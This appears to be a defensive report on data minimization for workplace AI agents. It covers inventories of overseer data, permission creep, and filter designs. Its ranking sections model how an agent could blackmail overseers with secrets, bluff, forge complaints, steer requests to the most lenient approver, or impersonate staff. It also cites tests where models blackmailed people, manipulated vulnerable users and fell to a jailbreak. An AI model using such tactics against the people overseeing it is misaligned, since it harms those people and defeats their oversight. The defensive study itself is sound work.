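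Consumer agents are harder for a company to list, because employees can connect them without telling anyone. ChatGPT, for instance, can connect to a user's Gmail, calendar and Drive. If one of the approvers connected a work account to a personal AI assistant, it could read operations mail about the other four overseers. An assistant that handles a person's mail has to read some of it, but the company should know about that access.

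Such connections have also become easy to make. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to data and tools that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Within months, hundreds of companies had announced support for it, and people were downloading its software package more than three million times a week. A connector built to this standard can work with many agents. IT's list of approved connectors may therefore omit many that are in use.

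### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models for much of their internal work, including some of the oversight of those models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was widely used in the company's research, model training, security and safeguards, often as an autonomous agent. The model did not have permission to manage access controls. Withholding that permission is important because an agent that has it can give itself access to any restricted data about its overseers.

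The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, gives the clearest account of a model reading its overseers' conversations. As an extra check on whether its draft alignment assessment of Opus 4.8 was accurate and complete, Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos Preview to compare the draft with what staff had been saying. The instance had access to many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, which included the vast majority of the discussion of the assessment. It judged the draft broadly accurate and suggested a few places where it could better reflect the internal discussion.

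There was a good reason for this access, since a reviewer that sees only the finished draft can't tell whether it leaves out somebody's objection. But the people in those discussions are overseers in the fullest sense, and their messages presumably show who was worried, who was easily satisfied and who disagreed with whom. Anthropic reports no misuse of this access. In the inventory, the chat cells for everyone who took part in those channels were open.

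Without an instruction to avoid it, Mythos Preview also found material about its own earlier review, for the Opus 4.7 card, and produced a very similar review instead of starting afresh. Anthropic dealt with this by asking it not to read discussion of previous reviews and pointing out where it should be careful. This seems to have been enough to get a fresh opinion, but it would be a weak way to protect overseer data, because the model could still read the messages. The inventory should mark such a cell as open, even if someone has clearly told the agent to stay out.

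The Mythos Preview card describes a more casual case, a Claude bot in Anthropic's main social Slack channel. The bot has light instructions to reply when someone addresses it, or when it has something thoughtful or funny to add. After Anthropic moved it to a newer version of Mythos Preview, it posted that it had read its "continuity notes" and so knew about a joke involving a lawyer. This is harmless, and the staff evidently enjoy it, but it shows that an agent can learn about office jokes and friendships that nobody would enter in a database, and pass that knowledge to its successor. A company that replaces a model should therefore not assume that the new one knows nothing about the staff.

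METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents an outside pilot assessment of the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the tester who worked inside Anthropic found that the weaknesses a model could exploit included "expansive permissions".

### The example company's grid

Suppose the example company's administrator connects their own work account to get the operations agent working quickly. The company then fills in the grid, marking a cell as open if the agent can read anything of that kind about that person.

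| Overseer | Mail | Calendar | Chat | HR record | Credentials | Public profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Open | Open | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Administrator | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Log analyst | Open | Open | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
| First approver | Open | Open | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Second approver | Open | Open | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |

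Of the 30 cells, 22 are open. All five mail cells are open because the administrator's mailbox contains messages from the other four overseers. The calendar cells are open because colleagues can see one another's calendars, and the chat cells because all five share channels. The agent can find the public profiles with its browser. The HR system shows each employee only their own page, so the agent can read only the administrator's. The last open cell is also the administrator's, because the administrator keeps some passwords in a notes file.

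Five of the 22 open cells, those for the public profiles, would stay open even if the company disconnected the administrator's account. The other 17 depend on that account. Giving the agent a service account could close many of them, but only if the company did not grant the new account the same access.

A manager's account may contain more about the people who work for that manager than the administrator's account does, though people tend to worry about IT accounts because those accounts can change systems. If both team leads report to the head of operations, and the head of operations had connected an account instead of the administrator, the agent could probably also read the team leads' HR pages. That would make 24 open cells.

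The eight closed cells also need checking. The log analyst's HR record is closed, but the log analyst requests leave through the ticket system, which the agent handles, so the same facts may be open to the agent there. The company should record that beside the cell. Credentials have a different weakness. An administrator usually can't read a colleague's password but can reset it, so an agent with permission to reset passwords in the administrator's name could take over an account whose credential cell is marked closed. The company should list the actions the agent can take separately, because the grid covers only what the agent can read.

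The count also treats very different cells alike. An open mail cell might mean three messages about a printer or ten years of correspondence. This is why the company records the route in each cell in step 4. An entry like "Shared calendar, titles only" is much more informative than "open" and shows which setting to change.

### Permission creep

A grid may become inaccurate within months because agents tend to gain permissions and seldom lose them, a problem called permission creep. Microsoft describes a typical case in which a team gives an agent broad read access, because that is quick and the first task only needs reading. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Nobody redesigns the role, and the team grants broader access than it meant to.

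The operations agent might start with access to the inbox alone. In March, somebody gives it the approvers' calendars so it can ask for approval when they are at their desks. In April, it gets meeting transcripts because one team wants summaries. The team stops using the summaries in May, but the agent still has the transcripts. Each change was reasonable at the time. Microsoft notes that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice, and that the fastest way to create a long-term risk is to grant a broad administrator role to get a pilot working and never revisit it.

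Delegated access can also grow without anyone changing the agent's settings. If the administrator joins a confidential project about restructuring the operations department, the agent can read that project's files from the same day. A review of the agent's settings and access requests would not reveal this, because the access was requested for the administrator.

Microsoft sells tools for managing permissions, and its guidance gives no figures for how common the problem is. A company can measure the problem in its own systems fairly easily by listing every permission the agent has and checking the logs for which ones it used in the past three months. If the agent has 20 permissions and used 12, the other 8, or 40%, are probably excess. This method will miss permissions that the agent uses but doesn't need, and it may wrongly count ones the agent needs only once a year, such as access to the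 annual budget folder.

Microsoft recommends reviewing access regularly and getting fresh approval whenever the agent's work changes materially. The company using the agent should also redo the relevant row when an overseer is replaced. A new log analyst has different mail, habits and public traces, and the agent's permissions were set without that person in mind.

### Aggregation

Connectors that are harmless individually can still reveal a lot about a person in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that can read a company's mail, documents, tickets and source code. Its access to any one of these may seem to carry little risk, but the agent can put together what it finds in all four.

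Suppose a log analyst blocks out two hours on the calendar every Tuesday, and there is a ticket to move the analyst's on-call shift away from Tuesday evenings. The analyst also complains in a chat channel about the price of parking near the hospital and is raising money online for a kidney charity. Whoever runs each of these systems could reasonably conclude that their own part contains nothing sensitive. An agent that can read all four may conclude that the analyst is having dialysis and hasn't told the company.

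The guess might also be wrong, since the patient could be the analyst's father. But a wrong guess can still affect how an agent writes to someone, and a threat to tell a manager about an illness could be frightening even if the details were inaccurate. The company can't fix this by deleting the sensitive record, because there isn't one.

The usual approval process is bad at finding these cases because it covers one connector at a time. In the example grid, the agent has four kinds of data about the log analyst, which can combine in 11 ways: six pairs, four sets of three, and all four together. If the company also connected the HR system, there would be 26 combinations. Most combinations reveal nothing interesting, but the process that approved the four connectors didn't cover any of the 11.

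Microsoft advises companies to use tools that analyse an agent's permissions in aggregate, because the real risk often comes from combining several roles that are each reasonable on their own. A company can do a simple version by hand with the grid. Someone reads along one overseer's row with the actual data open and writes down what a stranger could work out about that person. The overseer is the best judge of the result, since only they know which guesses are right and which would hurt. The exercise puts all of that information in one document, so the company should keep it where the agent can't read it.

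## Ranking the data by what it would let an agent do

The example company's grid has 22 open cells, and the administrator can't close them all at once. To decide where to start, the company can ask how much each kind of data would improve the agent's ability to threaten, persuade or impersonate an overseer. Only the improvement counts, because an agent that knows nothing about a person can still argue with them, lie to them or bluff.

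Researchers have measured this difference for persuasion and for phishing, though they haven't always isolated it. Coercion is much harder to study because blackmailing volunteers with their real secrets would be unethical, so that part of the ranking relies mostly on reasoning.

### Personal details and persuasion

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 short online debates with 900 people in the US. Each person argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In half the debates, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

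The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with the six facts than against a person without them. The odds were 21.9% higher against GPT-4 without the facts and slightly lower against a person with them, but both of these differences could easily be due to chance.

The 81.2% compares a model that had the six facts with a human who didn't, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had anyway. To rank the data, we need to compare GPT-4's results with and without the facts. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error, which *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed. The facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with the facts making no difference and with them more than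 doubling the odds.

A far larger study found that giving AI models personal information made them only slightly more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade people of a given position in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Without personal information, they moved people's agreement by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personal information added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth as much.

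The researchers tried three ways of using the information. They put the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it into the model's prompt. They also trained models on conversations labelled with those opinions and nine demographic and political facts. Finally, they used the same information to train a second model that picked the most persuasive of several replies. None of these methods added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be persuasive, and an agent can argue that way without knowing anything about the listener.

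A smaller trial from September 2026 found a much larger effect with a different kind of data. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) asked 240 people to rank three similarly promising pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. It used the same evidence and order of arguments for everyone, but it matched its style to some participants' personalities and framed the arguments around some participants' demographics and values.

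Framing the arguments this way raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Matching the participants' style had no reliable effect. Participants noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. If approvers react similarly, a staff survey about trust in the agent would miss the influence.

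*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one of its two studies. Messages tailored to a different sort of person from the recipient consistently did worse than generic ones.

A company could also withhold everything personal and still have a persuasive agent. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario that none of the 407 participants knew anything about. The results suggest that people were more likely to defer to the assistant than to the expert, even without personalisation.

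### Why the results differ

The correction removes part of the disagreement, because the corrected debate result is too imprecise to contradict the large study. The stock trial is harder to reconcile with that study, but differed from it in two ways that probably matter.

The stock study used people's values, from which a persuader can learn what they care about. Age and party membership give only a rough guess at that. The choice was also easier to influence, because participants had only just learned about the three stocks and the evidence supported any order, whereas people have often held their political opinions for years. An approver's decisions are often more like the stock choice. Someone deciding whether to pay a supplier today or wait for a missing form weighs one inconvenience against another, and an agent that knows which one the approver hates can emphasise it. Still, the study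 tested one task with 60 people in each of four groups, and the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) said their earlier study, which found no effect from tailoring political messages to demographics, might show only a lower bound on what AI could do. The newest models in the 2025 experiments dated from that spring, and larger models were generally more persuasive. Today's models would probably be more persuasive overall, but it's unclear whether they would also gain more from personal data.

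None of these experiments resembles working with a colleague for months. The participants talked for a few minutes to a stranger who knew only their survey answers. The operations agent may have a year of an approver's mail, and the approver may have seen the agent be right for a year. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested personalisation, and most of the studies it covered used one-off scenarios, such as rating a single message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that even studies that measured whether persuasion worked measured beliefs but not changes in behaviour.

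The closest evidence on a longer acquaintance is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked to a model about relationships every day for five days. One group's model had a memory of the earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long personal questionnaire, and a third's started afresh each day. How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated exposure and less with personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

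If the same is true at work, some of the agent's influence over its approvers comes from dealing with them every day, and restricting data won't remove that influence. But five days is a short time, and the model was giving advice and had nothing to gain from the answer.

### Choosing whom to persuade

An average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. Dassanayake and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Williams and colleagues trained models to get good feedback from users. The models learned to identify vulnerable users and manipulate them into giving positive ratings, for example by encouraging harmful behaviour, while treating other users appropriately.

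Later work only partly shows who is susceptible. In exploratory analyses, Rahman and colleagues found signs that people with less investment expertise were easier to persuade. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's also changed their rankings more, even though they judged its advice less correct. Hackenburg and colleagues confirmed that training on people's reactions makes a model more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. Using it to choose replies added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open models, a gain that came from general patterns in what persuades people.

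The operations agent could benefit from differences in approvers' susceptibility without rewording its requests. Suppose one approver refuses 20% of them and the other refuses 2%. If the agent alternates between the two, they refuse 11% of its requests. If it always asks the more lenient approver, the rate falls to 2%. It needs only a record of who approved what, which the company probably regards as an ordinary system log. The same record shows which reasons worked with each approver and at what time of day. No experiment has measured how much an agent would gain from one approver's history, which contains far less data than 56,283 conversations, so the place of approval histories in the ranking is partly a judgment.

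### Research on the target in phishing

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a credential, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. Unlike in a debate, personal details here mainly make the sender look genuine. The approvers already know the operations agent is genuine, so these studies are more relevant to impersonation than to persuasion.

The best field experiment is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), which included 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers' program searched the web for each email address, summarised what it found and wrote a tailored email, for about three cents each. Recipients clicked the link in 10.0% of these emails, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by a model and 4.1% for one written by a person.

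The gap of almost three to one probably overstates what the research added. Most people who received the generic emails had no public information online. Among the 600 who did, the click rate for generic emails ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across groups. Also, the generic emails were about a password and a staff survey, while the tailored ones were mostly about things like conferences and collaborations.

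People with the most public information clicked on tailored emails about half as often as the others, partly, it seems, because the models paraphrased long profiles until few concrete details remained. A human expert who spent five minutes reading the same kind of information and two minutes writing got clicks from 24 of 99 people. The researchers ran small models on their own hardware, and a current frontier model would probably make better use of a long profile.

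*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) found that 54% of people clicked on emails that an AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for a control group. The control emails were based on ordinary spam, so the gap reflects better writing as well as the research.

To study which details matter, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working adults in the US to judge emails that GPT-4o had written using increasing amounts of information about the participants. They knew the emails were fake and said what they would do with each one.

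| What the model knew | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 43.0% |

Only the last level differed clearly from the first. Relationships also made a large difference in an earlier experiment, where information from the target's social network raised the phishing success rate from 16% to 72% (cited in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026). A company should therefore worry more about records of who works with whom, and on what, than about job descriptions.

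Francia and colleagues also collected people's reasons for being suspicious. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because they don't write lesson plans. Of 62 comments about the choice of channel, 58 were negative, often because such a request would normally arrive by phone or in Teams. An outside attacker has to guess such details, but the operations agent has seen hundreds of real requests, so it would know where they arrive and how they look.

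### Why a secret is worth more than a trait

A threat works on someone if giving in seems better than refusing. Let *L* be what the person would lose if the agent carried out the threat and *K* what it costs them to give in. Let *p* be the chance that the agent carries out the threat if they refuse, and *q* the chance that it does so even if they give in. A person who weighed this up coolly would give in when

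(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *K*.

Suppose the head of operations would find exposure of the hotel claim as bad as losing £30,000, and postponing the agent's replacement as bad as losing £3,000. The threat then works if refusing raises the chance of exposure by more than ten percentage points. An agent that has a copy of the bill and can email the finance director would easily meet that condition. Real people don't calculate like this, and many would refuse on principle or report the threat, but the formula still shows what each kind of data contributes.

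The secret supplies *L*, and a document proving it raises *p*. A trait usually does neither. If the agent knows that the log analyst is anxious, it can choose its words accordingly, but it still needs something to threaten the analyst with. Using a secret also takes little skill. The model in the blackmail test only had to connect two emails.

A secret doesn't have to involve wrongdoing. An illness, an application for another job or a rude remark about a colleague may be enough, as long as somebody doesn't know about it yet. If the head of operations tells the finance director about the hotel claim, *L* drops to almost nothing, even though the bill is still in the inbox.

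The agent may not need a record of a secret to learn it. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that an AI could get compromising information directly from an employee after building trust over many conversations, so an overseer's own chats with the agent belong in the ranking.

### Invented accusations and bluffs

An agent that knows no secret about an approver can make one up. A false accusation of harassment could get the approver fired, so *L* can be large even if they have done nothing wrong. The agent could also bluff about having evidence. For example, the message "I know what happened in Leeds" may frighten an approver who did something there that they want to hide.

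None of the experiments above tested threats, true or invented. The closest evidence is from phishing, where messages can be mostly fiction and still look real. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues generated about 18,000 emails from the public posts of 200 Instagram users. The users' profiles contained eight or nine distinct names of people, places and organisations on average, but the emails contained between 17 and 50, most of them invented. An email typically included only one or two real details about the user. People still found these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails.

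A bluff might likewise need only one or two true details, such as the date of a trip and the name of the hotel. Without them, the agent has to be vague or guess, and the phishing and donation studies suggest that wrong guesses make a message less convincing. Withholding data therefore makes threats less credible, but not impossible.

It also doesn't address forged proof. If the operations agent can create tickets, it could file a complaint about an approver under a customer's name and then offer to withdraw it. So the company should rank the agent's permission to create or change records about overseers along with the data it can read.

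### The ranking for the example company

The table ranks data by how much it adds to what the agent could do without it, with the most urgent to protect at the top.

| Rank | Data | Main use | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credentials, including the administrator's notes file and any power to reset passwords | Impersonation | The agent could forge an approval without influencing anybody | Judgment, based on how approvals work |
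| 2 | Secrets and the documents that prove them, such as the hotel bill and sick notes; permission to alter records about overseers | Coercion | They supply the harm and make the threat credible | The blackmail test shows that models have used secrets; the effect on real people, and the place of altered records, are judgment |
| 3 | Private mail and chat, including overseers' chats with the agent | All three | They show what each person cares about and how each one writes | Framing around values raised changes of mind from 35.0% to 59.2% in one trial; the rest is judgment |
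| 4 | Records of who approved or refused what | Persuasion | The agent could pick the more lenient approver and reuse what worked | Mostly judgment, with some support from models that learned to target vulnerable users |
| 5 | Calendars and rotas | Coercion, impersonation | They allow guesses about secrets and supply true details for a bluff | Judgment |
| 6 | Shared projects and working relationships | Impersonation | They make a false message fit the recipient's work | Stated willingness to click rose from 31.9% to 43.0%; its place below calendars is judgment |
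| 7 | Public profiles | Impersonation | They help an outsider most; an agent inside the company already knows much of this | Clicks rose from about 4% to 10.0%, though the groups differed; the low rank is judgment |
| 8 | Age, gender, politics and personality | Persuasion | They add little to an argument | 0.43 points out of 100 in the largest study; matching style had no reliable effect |

An item takes the highest rank that applies to it. An approver's politics belong in row 8 if everyone in the office knows them, but in row 2 if the approver has kept them private for good reason. A mailbox takes the rank of the highest-ranked item in it, so the operations inbox is in row 2 as long as it contains the hotel bill.

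The order of rows 3 and 4 is the most debatable. The company would have good reason to swap them if its approvers handle hundreds of small requests a week, because the agent then has many chances to learn what works on each approver, and nobody spends long on any one decision.

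## Deciding what the agent may read

The example company now knows which data to protect first. But the operations agent still has to answer mail, book meetings and get payments approved, and some of that work requires information about the overseers. To apply data minimization, the company has to decide what information each task requires, then find a way to give the agent only that information.

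### A procedure for each task

The company can take the agent's tasks one at a time:

1. Write the task in a sentence, including what counts as finished.
2. List the fields it needs, meaning single items such as a date, an amount or a job title.
3. Choose the least revealing form of each field that still lets the agent finish.
4. Refuse everything else by default, and give the agent a way to ask for more.

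An agent might be asked to get every supplier payment over £5,000 approved on the day the invoice arrives. It needs the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the due date. It also needs to know whether an approver is at work and how to reach one. It doesn't need to know why another approver is away, or what any approver wrote last month.

Step 2 calls for a strict test, because almost any information might turn out to be useful. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of what agents read, asks whether removing an item would prevent the agent from completing the task correctly. Information that only confirms an answer or adds background fails this test. *PrivacyPeek* recommends that the person responsible for the work draw up the list with a privacy reviewer or similar expert, and that the agent have no say in it.

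Refusing by default also blocks tools that nobody has assessed yet. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* describes a prototype in which a user lets an assistant open files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool for sending email and another that tracks the user's behaviour. If the system checks each tool call against what the user agreed to, both new tools stay off until the user approves them. Otherwise, the assistant can use them immediately.

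If the list of what the agent may read is too short, the agent may go looking for whatever is missing, so it needs a way to ask. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents web forms that asked for something the user hadn't supplied. In a product-return task, GPT-5.4 Mini opened 22% of the sensitive sources outside its task when it had everything it needed, and 46% when one item was missing. Not every model or task followed this pattern. In a job application that lacked an email address, three models invented one in every run. When the agents had complete information and an ordinary form, they finished 83% of tasks, and none of the failures involved an unauthorised disclosure.

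### Less revealing forms

Most of the information that the operations agent needs about its overseers has a less revealing form:

| Instead of | The agent gets | What this hides |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar entries | Free/busy times | Titles, places, guests and notes |
| Approvers' names | A role label, such as "approver on duty" | Who is deciding |
| Whole messages | Extracted fields, such as supplier, amount and due date | Asides, signatures and older messages quoted underneath |
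| Leave records | A yes or no to "Is this person at work today?" | The reason for an absence and its length |
| Permanent access to a mailbox | Access to one thread until the task is finished | The rest of the mailbox |

Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, gives similar advice to companies under EU data-protection law. For example, a purchasing agent may need only a supplier's risk score, not the litigation files behind it. Webber also recommends giving agents data only for the short time they need it and revoking access when they finish.

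Free/busy times still show the log analyst's two blocked hours every Tuesday, the pattern that let the agent guess at an illness. A tool that returns three slots this week when everyone is free reveals less than one that returns a month of busy blocks. The agent could still rebuild the pattern by querying the tool often enough, so the company should also limit how far ahead the agent can look.

Role labels also stop the agent from always choosing the more lenient approver to get more requests approved, provided the ticket system sends each request to whoever is on duty. With only two approvers, the agent may soon recognise them by how they write. The company can prevent that by having them answer with a button and a reason from a fixed list.

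Extracted fields are easy to provide when the data is already in a database. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, an agent needs two blood-test results. The database returns only those two fields if the agent names them, but a request for all fields also returns the patient's national identity number and home address. A company can remove the option to request all fields. Extracting fields from email is harder because a person or program has to read the whole message first.

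### Contextual integrity

What an agent should see depends on its task, so a list of sensitive topics is a poor guide. An agent that books travel may learn that an approver uses a wheelchair, since the approver would tell a human travel clerk the same thing. It should not see a complaint the approver made to HR.

Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. Under the theory, whether a flow of information fits the setting it came from depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which the sender passes it on, such as in confidence. If the agent opens a sick note that the log analyst sent to HR, the person and the illness are the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed.

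*AgentPrivArena* compared contextual integrity with two simpler rules by changing only the rule that a checker applied to agents' outgoing messages. Without the checker, agents disclosed protected information in 46.8% of tasks. This fell to 26.5% when the rule barred identifying people other than the user, 19.7% when it barred sharing anything the task didn't need, and 17.8% when the checker applied contextual integrity. The last two results are close, so a company that finds contextual integrity cumbersome probably loses little by asking only whether the task needs the information.

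The company can ask whether an overseer would expect the agent to have a piece of their personal information, given why they shared it. People may disagree about the answer, because office agents are too new for anyone to have firm expectations about them.

### Three difficulties

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* lists three reasons data minimization is harder for agents than for ordinary software, citing a 2026 Google technical report.

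The "semantic boundary problem" is the difficulty of knowing which data a plain-language request needs. Suppose someone asks the operations agent why an invoice is late. The answer may be in the supplier's mail or the finance system, or it may be that an approver was in hospital. Nobody can list the fields the agent needs for such a request in advance without already knowing part of the answer. The company can write lists for common requests and have a person handle unusual ones, but this makes the agent less useful for the questions people find hardest.

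"Model context contamination" occurs when unwanted data enters the text that the model works from. For example, an agent searches for an invoice number and gets back a thread of nine messages, one of which mentions an approver's surgery. That message then remains in the text for every later step of the session. Deleting it makes it harder to recover later, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, the agent has already read it. A human check before the agent sends something also comes too late. Cheong and colleagues therefore suggest that it would be more useful for people to approve which sources the agent opens than to approve the finished form.

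The third difficulty, "tool over-privilege", is that agents often get connectors with more permissions than they need, because nobody knows the exact requirements at setup. Even a careful administrator may find no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365, there was more than one minimal set, and the alternatives always allowed different operations. For Google, the figure was 3.2%. Microsoft's own scale doesn't help much in choosing, because it gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses a program can call) and one that reaches 355. The ranking of overseer data is more useful. If one set exposes private mail and another exposes only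 calendars, the company should choose the second.

### Do agents hold back when told to?

Several benchmarks suggest that giving the agent access to everything and telling it to read only what it needs works badly, although it would be the easiest approach.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks, using copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. Each task came with a chat, an email or some notes that mixed relevant facts with private ones. In one task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code with a short comment. The chat it was given also mentioned someone's upcoming absence, and the agent included that in the comment. Agents built on GPT and Llama models leaked private facts in 12% to 46% of tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used a different setup, did so in about 10%.

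These figures count what agents wrote, but what they read is more important for overseer data. Zhang and colleagues tested ten agents on 1,182 cases, each of which the agent could finish without opening anything outside the task. A small Llama model read outside material anyway in 7% of cases, the lowest share, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 52%, the highest. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to read more than they should (rank correlation 0.82). GPT-5.1 was a partial exception, with one of the highest completion rates but excess reading in 21% of cases.

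Adding a privacy instruction reduced excess reading from 48% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 21% to 12% for GPT-5.1. More than half of the excess reading remained for every agent given the instruction. Confidentiality labels didn't reliably help either. GPT-5.1 recognised the labels in its reasoning but read the material anyway.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. *AgentPrivArena* tested some newer models, including GPT-5.4, and 79.2% of the protected facts in its tasks reached the agent. Many of those facts were in the same messages as the information the agent needed, so the result doesn't show that newer models are more likely to read private information unnecessarily. It does suggest that even an agent that looks only for what it needs will read a lot of private material if the company gives it whole messages.

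Privacy may be particularly difficult to protect in offices. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of company workflows, found a persistent conflict between finishing the work and protecting privacy, which grew worse with the volume and density of data that real companies have. Some ordinary, well-meant user instructions made agents leak more and also leave out essential information. A test that counted only leaks would miss the omissions and give a perfect score to an agent that refused every task. *Capable but Careless* (2026) avoids this by scoring agents both on sharing what the setting requires and on withholding the rest.

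### Filtering before the agent reads

If instructions are unreliable, the company needs something between the data and the agent. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design from Google, meant to stop outsiders from tricking a personal assistant into revealing its user's data. An outsider might claim that aliens had invaded and would attack unless the assistant answered truthfully. One such message reduced the share of private data protected by a Gemini Ultra assistant from 94% to 45%.

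The solution uses two models. The user states the task, and the first model, the minimizer, selects the data the task needs. It never sees anything the outsider writes. The second model talks to the outsider but has only the data the minimizer selected, so it can't reveal the rest even if the outsider tricks it. If the outsider asks for more, the user decides whether to share it. With this arrangement, the assistant protected 97% of the private data under the same attack.

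To protect overseers, a company has to treat the agent as Bagdasarian and colleagues treated the outsider. The minimizer should take its instructions from the written task and receive nothing from the agent, which could otherwise argue for more access. Any request for more access should go to a person.

The minimizer itself reads everything, including the sick notes. If it is a language model, the company has moved the problem to a second model. That is still an improvement if the minimizer has no memory or tools and can only return a fixed list of fields, because it then has little opportunity to use what it reads. For structured data, such as calendars and databases, ordinary software can do the filtering, so no language model has to read the unfiltered data.

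Bagdasarian and colleagues tested their design on invented user profiles with 26 neat fields each, which are far easier to filter than an inbox. Zharmagambetov and colleagues tried a simple filter on chats and emails, using GPT-4o to remove unnecessary data before the agent saw them. Leaks by a GPT-4o agent fell from 36.2% of tasks to 14.2%. A privacy instruction with worked examples reduced leaks to 8.5%, so they preferred it to the filter. That makes sense for keeping data from outsiders, but the instruction still lets the agent read everything. The filter also probably missed more than the 14.2% suggests, because the test measured only the private facts that the agent repeated, not all those it saw.

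Later designs put the filter in other places. *PrivacySkills* (2026) cites PrivWeb, which redacts sensitive content in the interfaces shown to an agent. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* recommends interceptors, which sit between an agent and its tools and can inspect, filter or change what passes through. These interceptors are part of the Model Context Protocol, which 16 of the 22 companies in the paper's audit use in their own products. An interceptor would suit the example company well because it could cut a thread down to the invoice fields before the agent received it.

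Many products and prototypes described as privacy protection check what the agent sends rather than what it reads. *AgentPrivArena*'s checker, for example, cut leaks by more than half, but the share of protected facts reaching the agent fell only from 79.2% to 74.2%. Cheong and colleagues removed over 96% of unauthorised disclosures by checking forms just before submission, but this did not limit what the agent could open beforehand. *ToolMinimize* (2026) rewrites an agent's tool calls to remove unnecessary personal data, and found about 3.7 such items per call. None of the three stops the agent from reading the log analyst's sick notes.

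### What the agent loses

An agent with less information may do worse work. How much worse depends on the method:

| Safeguard | Effect on privacy | Does the agent still read the data? | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before reading (Zharmagambetov and colleagues, GPT-4o) | Tasks with a leak fell from 36.2% to 14.2% | Only what the filter lets through | Completed tasks fell from 45.5% to 42.7% |
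| Privacy instruction with examples (same test) | Tasks with a leak fell from 36.2% to 8.5% | Yes | Completed tasks fell from 45.5% to 41.5% |
| Check on outgoing messages (*AgentPrivArena*) | Tasks with a leak fell from 46.8% to 17.8% | Yes, nearly as much as before | Helpfulness went from 2.60 to 2.59 out of 3 |
| Strict instructions about sources (Cheong and colleagues) | Tasks completed without a violation rose from 10.3% to 23.3% | Often | Completed tasks fell to 29.8% |

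With the filter in the first row, agents completed 7 fewer tasks out of 246, which seems acceptable. The strict instructions in the last row hurt performance much more, but the size of the drop is unclear because Cheong and colleagues give the starting figure as 41.1% in one place and 52.8% in another. Some agents became so cautious that they entered "N/A" in required fields. In *ToolMinimize*'s comparison, agents completed only 3% of tasks with a stricter checker, while rewriting the calls let them complete every task with almost as little exposure. *AgentPrivArena*'s checker barely changed average helpfulness, but in one task it removed so much detail that the message no longer answered the question.

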